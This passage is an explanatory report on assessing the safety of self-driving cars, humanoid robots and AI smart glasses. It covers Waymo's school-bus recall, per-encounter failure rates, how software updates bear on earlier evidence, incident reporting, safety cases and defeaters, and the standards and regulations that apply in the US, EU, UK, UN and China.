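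The school districts had evidence of more cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May, with no injuries. The Austin district documented 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one that happened just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

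Waymo explained the cause in its December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had recognised a school bus and stopped for it sometimes drove on because the software wrongly treated the car as being in the bus's way.

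The first event that Waymo traced to this cause happened on September 22. Its engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions. Atlanta's count began about three months before the August release, so some of its six cases may have had a different cause.

Waymo told KSAT that the update had made its cars "better than human drivers in this important area". By then, the Austin district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

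*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This happened at 7:55 in the morning, during the hours when the district had asked Waymo to stop operating.

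An update to the car's driving software wouldn't necessarily prevent that kind of error, because the remote assistant, who was there to help with uncertain cases, gave the car permission to break the law. An assessor should therefore ask how often remote assistants answer such questions wrongly and whether the car can reject an answer that conflicts with what its cameras show.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

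That may reflect a real improvement, but citations undercount violations. Waymo reported in its filing that the first event in September 2025 didn't lead to a citation. To check the claim, NHTSA would need every recorded violation and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer saying its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the figure is 2,000 and schools were open for 25 weeks between March and the query, the cars met 50,000 buses. If they passed none of them illegally, the rule of three would put the true rate below about one in 17,000, but a count of citations can't support that figure.

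Human drivers are also a poor standard here, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 had human drivers. Waymo's cars could do better than that and still regularly endanger children, because they run the same software and can repeat the same mistake in every city.

### What a good average can hide

None of the school-bus violations caused a reported collision, so they don't appear in Waymo's crash rates at all. Even if they had caused crashes, the effect on the average could have been small. Suppose a situation makes up a share $w$ of the miles, and the car crashes $r_1$ times as often as people there and $r_2$ times as often elsewhere. If people's crash rate is the same in both, the overall ratio is

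$$r = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2$$

If a self-driving car crashes 20 times as often as human drivers in a situation that makes up 0.1% of its miles, and 82% less often everywhere else, its overall crash rate relative to human drivers is $r$ = 0.001 × 20 + 0.999 × 0.18 ≈ 0.20. The company could still truthfully report 80% fewer crashes than human drivers.

For this reason, developers should also publish how often their systems fail in the dangerous situations they have identified, measured per encounter rather than per mile. For school buses, they would report illegal passes per thousand stopped buses encountered. They should publish similar rates for police officers directing traffic, closed lanes and people using wheelchairs.

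### Smoke and floods

Some recalls concern scenes that the cars didn't handle as a person would. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

Waymo issued a recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. The failure was in recognising what the water meant for driving, which is also part of scene understanding, so better detection alone might not have fixed it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA.

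The public accounts don't attribute any of these failures to a multimodal model. The school-bus filing gives the cause as a change in the prediction of other road users and identifies the driving software as a whole. The defect description in the flood recall doesn't mention a particular model either, and Engadget describes the Zoox problem only as a "software glitch".

That doesn't rule out such a model. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows a design in which the component that predicts what other road users will do also receives output from Waymo's vision-language model. But the slides don't establish that the recalled software used this design, or that the vision-language model contributed to the error. Regulators could settle the question by requiring recall filings to name the component that failed and the inputs it received.

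### What an update does to earlier evidence

The feature behind the school-bus violations had been in Waymo's cars before August 2025 without causing this behaviour. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, but that driving came before the release that introduced the fault, so it could not have exposed it. A software update can improve a system in many situations and still make it dangerous in one, so evidence gathered before the update may no longer apply where it matters most.

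A developer that restarted its count after each release would never collect enough miles. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and its replacement began to arrive on November 5. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 14 million miles in those seven weeks. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 21 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 20 times the national rate.

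More common events are more useful for detecting changes in safety. At Waymo's average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the company would expect about 9 in 14 million miles, though the actual count would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. If an update doubled the rate, the expected count would rise to about 19, and the company would probably notice. Counting injury crashes still wouldn't reveal the school-bus fault, because it caused no injuries.

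Waymo mostly combines the miles from all its software versions and says that separating them by version would weaken the statistics. It treats the record as a check on its process for approving releases. This is a fair use of old miles, since a process that has produced many safe releases is more likely to produce another. But the combined rate doesn't measure the current release. The recall is also evidence about the process, which let the fault through and took eight weeks from the first known event to finish the update.

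A developer that wants to reuse evidence from before an update has to show what the update left unchanged. It can run the old and new versions on the same recorded and simulated scenes, including every earlier incident, and have someone examine each case where the two versions behave differently. It can then release the update to a small part of the fleet first, to limit the harm from a shared fault, which can affect many cars at once. Engadget reported that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. Such clusters also violate the rule of three's assumption that events are independent.

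Updates also complicate recalls. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of recall procedures for software that keeps changing. Waymo has a point, because the cars may be running a later version by the time NHTSA asks whether a fix worked. NHTSA therefore needs to know which version each car was running during each incident.

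The same problem is harder to notice in smart glasses that send images to a model on a remote server, because the provider can replace the model without changing anything on the device. A new version may read crossing signals better in general but more often choose the signal for the wrong street. The glasses maker should repeat the crossing tests before users receive the new version, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

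### What incident reports should record

Self-driving car crashes now enter the public record within days. Waymo told NHTSA on January 23, 2026 that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica earlier that day. It filed the required report five days later. NHTSA wrote in its public summary that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries.

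This system doesn't require companies to report how far they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. It can also miss injuries that happen without a crash. Engadget cites a TechCrunch report that dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered injuries such as whiplash, often from sudden braking. The report is based on data from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, whose narrow reporting rules make the count incomplete.

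Almost no public incident reports exist for smart glasses and humanoid robots, and the United States has no equivalent of the Standing General Order for them. If a blind pedestrian falls after smart glasses give a wrong answer, the hospital may record a broken wrist but probably not the answer. Workplace records may include an injury caused by a robot, but not normally the command the robot's model issued. The lack of published injuries is therefore not evidence that these products are safe.

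Teoh and colleagues recommend several improvements to reporting for cars, including standard damage codes, monthly mileage by location and a ban on redacting whole descriptions. They also want each report to record whether the automation, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact. The table adapts their approach to smart glasses and humanoid robots.

| Record | Cars | Smart glasses | Humanoid robots |
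|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Miles by month, place and type of control | Hours of walking with the glasses on; number of questions | Hours of operation within reach of people |
| Events | Crashes, traffic violations, injuries from braking | Falls, collisions, steps into traffic after a message | Falls, unwanted contacts, dropped objects |
| System data | Software version, detected objects, planned path, remote answers | Model version, image, answer, delay | Software version, command, contact force, stop signals |
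| Circumstances | Road, weather, speed | Place, light, noise, use of a cane or guide dog | Task, load, floor, distance to people |
| Outcome | Injury on the police severity scale | Same scale | Same scale |

A maker needs to know how many hours its product was used to calculate an accident rate. If 1,000 wearers of smart glasses each walked for an hour a day for 100 days without a serious injury, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 serious injuries per 100,000 hours. Without a record of hours, the maker would have only a list of accidents, and a widely used product could look worse than a more dangerous one with few users.

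Reports from glasses also create a privacy problem, because the images may show strangers, private letters or the inside of someone's home. The glasses could store recent images on the device and send them only if the wearer agrees after an incident. Public reports could then describe the scene without including the images, while an independent investigator could see the originals.

Wearers often won't know that an answer was wrong, so a reporting button won't catch every error. The maker also needs sighted people to check a random sample of the answers given to wearers who consent, as the researchers did in the diary study. A humanoid robot's sensors can record every fall and hard contact automatically, so less depends on the judgement of a company that has a reason to call an impact minor.

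## The safety case and the rules it must satisfy

Someone has to decide whether a developer's tests, safeguards and incident records justify using a system near people. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Some laws require a safety case, others require a different kind of proof, and many products in this field can be sold with neither.

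### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts from a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for a pedestrian who steps into its lane". The developer splits the claim into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as test results or calculations. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the original claim. It is easy to leave out, but test reports alone don't show why a car that passes the tests will stop for a pedestrian.

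The case also includes its assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake and where it drives. Many developers diagram the whole case in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, evidence and assumptions so that a reader can see which claims lack support.

A *defeater* is a fact that would undo part of the argument. A recording of the car detecting a pedestrian too late shows that the claim is false. If the developer learns that the test images were in the model's training data, the claim may still be true, but the test is no longer a reason to believe it. A good safety case lists the defeaters its writers could think of and what they did to rule each one out.

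### Detecting a person in time

One claim for the example car, travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, is that "the system detects a person in its path in time". The person comes into view 25 m away. If the car starts braking within 0.5 s, at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 m to stop. The claim holds if every row of the table holds.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
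| Stopping within 21 m is enough | Brake tests; records of where people first come into view | Worn tyres | People often step out from behind vans less than 21 m away |
| The cameras can see her | Tests of the input check in glare, fog and dirt | Visibility that worsens gradually | A drive in which glare hid someone and the check reported a clear view |
| The model misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 independent cases without a severe miss | Groups of people with few cases | Several misses with one cause; test images found in the training data |
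| It overestimates her distance by at most 4 m and places her in the right lane | Comparison with surveyed positions | Slopes; unusually short people | A type of road where the error exceeds 4 m |
| Braking starts within 0.5 s | Timing on the car's own computer, hot and fully loaded | Rare delays; misses in several frames running | A longer delay with no fallback |
| The car runs the version that passed the tests | Software records; repeat tests after each change | Changes made by suppliers | An update that bypassed the tests |

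Finding a defeater can improve the product. If people do step out 15 m ahead of the car, no improvement to the model will let the car stop in time from 50 km/h. It can stop within 15 m from about 40 km/h, so the developer can lower its speed beside parked vans and revise the claim.

The third row looks stronger than it is. Suppose 0.5% of the 30,000 cases, or 150, show someone in a wheelchair. By the rule of three, the true miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 2%, which is 200 times the limit. The developer could argue that the model recognises people in wheelchairs by the same features as everyone else, but more recordings of wheelchair users would be better evidence.

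Doubts also add up. If $c_i$ is the developer's confidence in sub-claim $i$, the confidence that all of them hold is at least

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - c_i)$$

With six sub-claims at 95% each, this guarantees only 70% for the whole claim. To guarantee 95% this way, each sub-claim needs about 99.2%, which raises the number of cases required without a severe miss from 30,000 to about 48,000. This still leaves out the chance that the table is missing a row, which nobody can calculate.

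This part of the case covers only detection. Another part must show that the car then brakes and, unlike Waymo's car in the May crash, stays stopped for as long as it should.

### When a supplier trains the model

A developer who builds on a general-purpose model usually cannot choose its training data or decide when it changes, as they could with a pedestrian detector they built themselves.

The safety case is weaker when the developer doesn't know what data the model was trained on. The developer can't show that the model has seen enough people in wheelchairs or on icy roads, so it has to find gaps by testing, which takes far more cases than checking a list of training images. The developer also can't rule out that the model has seen the test questions. The best solution is to test on images recorded with the product's own camera after the supplier finished training the model.

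The specification is also incomplete, because nobody can write down the correct answer to "What's in front of me?" for every street. No test can therefore show that the model meets a complete specification. A developer can still list errors the model must never make, such as reporting a "walk" signal when the user's own signal shows "don't walk". The list will be long, and it can cover only hazards that someone has identified.

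Model updates are the most practical problem. If a supplier replaces the model four times a year and each version needs 48,000 test cases, the developer must run 192,000 a year, and people have to examine the failures. The contract should fix the model version and guarantee notice before the supplier withdraws it, because otherwise the supplier can decide when the safety case expires.

Developers can avoid much of this by giving the general-purpose model a role in which its errors can't cause injury. In a car, the model's hints could be allowed to make the planner choose slower or more cautious driving, but never to shorten the gap to a pedestrian. Developers then have to show in the safety case that this limit works, which is much easier than showing that the model is right. They would still need a separate claim about unnecessary braking. This approach doesn't work for smart glasses, because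 the model's answers are what the product provides.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in road vehicles, requires a safety case. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings give a level from A to D that determines how strict the development process must be. For level D, the usual target for random hardware failures is under one in 100 million hours. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in ten hours of driving and the model misses one in 10,000 of these pedestrians. It would then miss one every 100,000 hours, a thousand times the target rate for hardware failures. But these misses are functional insufficiencies, so they come under ISO 21448 instead, which wasn't written as a guide to training neural networks.

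ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) fills part of that gap for AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Developers who follow it must set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data from collection to retirement, and write an assurance argument. It doesn't set an acceptable miss rate. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model will also struggle to supply the data records.

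ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing the whole automated vehicle. It covers Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person may have to take over when prompted, and Level 4, where nobody needs to take over while the car is within its operating conditions. The developer must still decide how much risk is acceptable and defend that choice.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the standard that deals most directly with safety cases for autonomous products. It lists many topics that a case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and misuse. It also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that would show during operation that a claim is false. For the example car, one indicator could be the share of pedestrians detected less than 21 m away. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe tests or a pass mark, so two developers can follow it and accept very different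 risks.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies to a single machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage comes with a template for the argument. The method is intended mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. For a general-purpose model, only the supplier has the records that the data and training stages require. A developer using such a model can therefore complete the other four stages properly but must replace these two with an explicit statement of doubt.

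These standards are voluntary unless a law, customer or insurer requires them. Makers of robots and glasses can also use UL 4600 and AMLAS, but the four ISO documents are for road vehicles.

### Can a safety case be honest?

The developer writes the safety case, often after it has spent the money and announced a launch date. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers looked for ways it could hurt someone.

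The safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft is a well-known example of what she criticizes. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who had recently prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that careful work could have revealed the danger.

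Independent reviewers can catch such failures, as defenders of safety cases argue, but they don't always do so. Haddon-Cave also criticised the work of QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser. A reviewer who reads only what the developer supplies, and hopes to be hired again, is a weak safeguard. Reviewers need the raw recordings, the freedom to run their own tests and a fee that doesn't depend on the result. A regulator could also check the reviewers, for instance by giving them a safety case with ten deliberate flaws and counting how many they find.

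Timing matters as much as independence. A developer that writes down the 4 m and 0.5 s limits before testing has to change something if a test fails, but one that writes the case after the launch decision can adjust the limits to fit the results. Leveson's objection is very strong against a case written after the launch decision. It is much weaker against one whose limits were set before testing, if somebody outside the project has the job of refuting it.

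### Cars in the United States

In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which NHTSA sets. No regulator approves a model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA investigates if a vehicle appears not to comply. In the EU, a maker needs type approval before it can sell a car, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*.

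The law requires FMVSS to be objective, which is easier to achieve with a measured stopping distance in a brake test than with a judgement about a safety argument. No federal standard yet covers automated driving as a whole. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million research consortium to help create the first such standards. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects to develop them by the end of the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. The administration ends in January 2029, before a three-year project begun in mid-2026 would finish.

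Several standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. FMVSS 135, for example, requires a foot control for the brakes. A maker that can't comply can apply for an exemption, as Amazon's Zoox did for a robotaxi without a steering wheel. NHTSA (2026) found that the robotaxi would be at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle and exempted it from parts of eight standards. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

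Morrison told Reuters that the Zoox systems perform better than the waived rules require, but that NHTSA still wants to make sure the automated driving works properly. The agency therefore sets conditions on the driving. It issues "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures, requires extra reports of crashes and of cars stopping where they shouldn't, and can withdraw the exemption. Zoox also can't sell the vehicles to the public. These conditions come closer to a review of scene understanding than anything in the eight standards.

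Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, meets every applicable standard. It started charging for rides in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency will consider how far the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to the car, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

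NHTSA followed this on September 10 with 21 demands for information under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving. NHTSA is already rewriting several of these rules, which supports the view that they are out of date, but the agency maintains that they remain in force until it finishes. It has also asked whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them.

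Tesla answered NHTSA by an October 30 deadline and asked the agency to treat the material as confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that the public file contains only letters about confidentiality and a 30-page guide for emergency crews. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, also found no information in the public version of the answers. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers* reports that in November Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, with deliveries estimated for December.

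Zoox is a precedent, since it had also certified its own vehicle before NHTSA investigated. NHTSA closed that case after granting a first exemption in August 2025, on condition that Zoox remove or cover its statements that the vehicle met all the standards. A similar settlement would be harder for Tesla, because an exemption on Zoox's terms would cap the number of vehicles and forbid sales to the public.

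The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab is about pedals, mirrors and the meaning of old rules, so its outcome does not depend on whether the car detects pedestrians in time.

### Cars under UN, British and Chinese rules

The UN rules adopted in Geneva on June 24, 2026 cover driving itself. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, the maker's procedures for finding and controlling risks. Makers must have that system audited, show that their simulators and other tests are credible, and keep monitoring the cars after release. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the cars must store safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

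The same requirements exist under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't require members to recognise each other's approvals. They voted for the rules, but each still has to decide how to put them into national law. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports a date of January 2027 from François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the rules. The January date is consistent with the 1958 agreement, which gives members six months to object to a new regulation.

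An approval will be only as reliable as the authority that reviews the safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. Suppose drunk, tired and reckless drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40% of the crashes. The other drivers have 60% of the crashes over 90% of the miles, so they crash at about 67% of the average rate. A car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver would still crash 20% more often than these careful drivers. The Act leaves how to measure a careful driver's safety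 to the principles and later guidance. The government has planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

China is writing mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4 in addition to the UN rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will add more detailed technical requirements and strengthen user training to prevent misuse.

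### Robots

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires makers to assess a machine's risks, reduce them and document the result. Makers can do this themselves for most machines, but an outside body must be involved when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone approaches. Lawyers may disagree about whether that phrase covers a model that stops learning before release. A maker can avoid the question by using a conventional certified person detector for the stop, which is also the better design.

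The technical standards for humanoids will arrive later than the law. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a trade guide examined five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published. The most important is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that fall over without power. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 said, in remarks reported by ZDNet Korea, that the project was approved in May 2025 and that its working group, which includes more than 120 experts from 17 countries, aims to publish the standard around May 2028.

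That leaves about 16 months in which makers must show that a walking robot meets EU law without a dedicated standard to follow. They can borrow from ISO 10218, but it doesn't specify how long a humanoid must stay upright after a power failure. Buyers should ask for the reasoning and test results behind the maker's chosen time. The same humanoid can also come under different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or as a service robot.

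China's plans are broader and less definite. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft that calls for at least 100 standards by 2028, covering tests, capability grades, identification numbers and safety. The draft was open for comment until September 23, 2026. It is a plan for writing standards, so it doesn't yet give assessors a force limit or a fall test to apply.

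### Smart glasses

Whether smart glasses count as a medical device depends mostly on what the maker claims they are for. EU law defines medical devices to include products intended to compensate for a disability. Glasses sold to help blind people find their way would probably qualify, while the same hardware sold to everyone for photos, music and general questions would not. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising are evidence of what it intends. A company that advertises general-purpose glasses with stories of blind people travelling alone therefore risks having them classed as a medical device.

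Such products closely fit a US category, the "electronic vision aid", which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines as a powered device for people with impaired vision or blindness that turns images of objects into sounds or touch signals. These aids are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and normally need no FDA review before sale. The rule predates language models, and the FDA doesn't test whether a device can tell one street's crossing signal from another's. Makers must still report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused.

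Only general consumer law and privacy rules cover the remaining glasses. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires makers to ensure that consumer products are safe, taking account of vulnerable users, and to report serious accidents. US makers must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by a wrong answer can claim compensation from the software's maker. These duties mostly take effect after an injury, and they depend on someone linking it to a wrong answer.

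### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include risk management, control of training data, event logs, human oversight and suitable accuracy. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The Machinery Regulation's date did not change.

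Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars. The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle approval law and requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act is therefore likely to affect carmakers through type approval.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied the high-risk duties to robots where AI served as a safety component and machinery law required an outside assessment. Lawmakers debated the overlap between the two laws during the 2026 amendments, so a robot maker should work from the amended text. A robot whose multimodal model performs no safety function may fall outside the high-risk category even if the model determines every movement.

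Glasses come under the Act's high-risk duties if they are a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A simple aid in the lowest EU device class generally doesn't need one, and ordinary consumer glasses aren't medical devices. So the product a blind person relies on most directly can be subject to the fewest duties.

The Act also has rules for suppliers of general-purpose models, in force since August 2025. Suppliers must give documentation to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. This helps with the problem of unknown training data, but a summary of sources can't show how many wheelchair users appear in the data.

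### What an assessor should demand

The last column gives the closest legal requirement. Where the entry is "none", the assessor has to rely on a contract, an insurer or the developer's consent.

| Setting | Evidence to demand | Rule that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Safety case with distances, delays and assumptions for each operating condition | UN rules, where a country applies them; no US federal standard |
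| Cars | Simulator runs with a pedestrian present and removed; miss rates by light, weather and type of person | UN rules require credible testing but not this test |
| Cars | Illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses, and similar rates for police signals and closed lanes | None; US crash reports and UN monitoring cover part of it |
| Cars | Proof that brakes, lights and mirrors comply, or an exemption | FMVSS in the United States; type approval in the EU |
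| Robots | Stopping time and distance in the worst posture; contact forces | EU Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment; ISO 10218 gives methods for industrial robots |
| Robots | Falls per thousand hours, and tests of kneeling after a power failure | EU machinery law in general terms; ISO 25785-1 when published |
| Robots | Hazards missed in a furnished test home | None specific |
| Glasses | The maker's written position on use while walking and crossing roads | Medical device law if sold as an aid; otherwise general duties to warn |
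| Glasses | False "walk" messages, delay to the last spoken word, and trials with blind users | EU device law requires evidence for the claimed use but not these tests |
| Glasses | A checked sample of real answers; falls and collisions per hour of use | None for the sample or the rate; serious accidents are reportable |
| All three | Model version, notice of supplier changes, and repeat tests before release | UN rules for cars, through the safety management system; mostly contracts elsewhere |
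| All three | An independent reviewer's full report, including unresolved objections | UN rules require audits for cars; UL 4600 calls for independent assessment but is voluntary |
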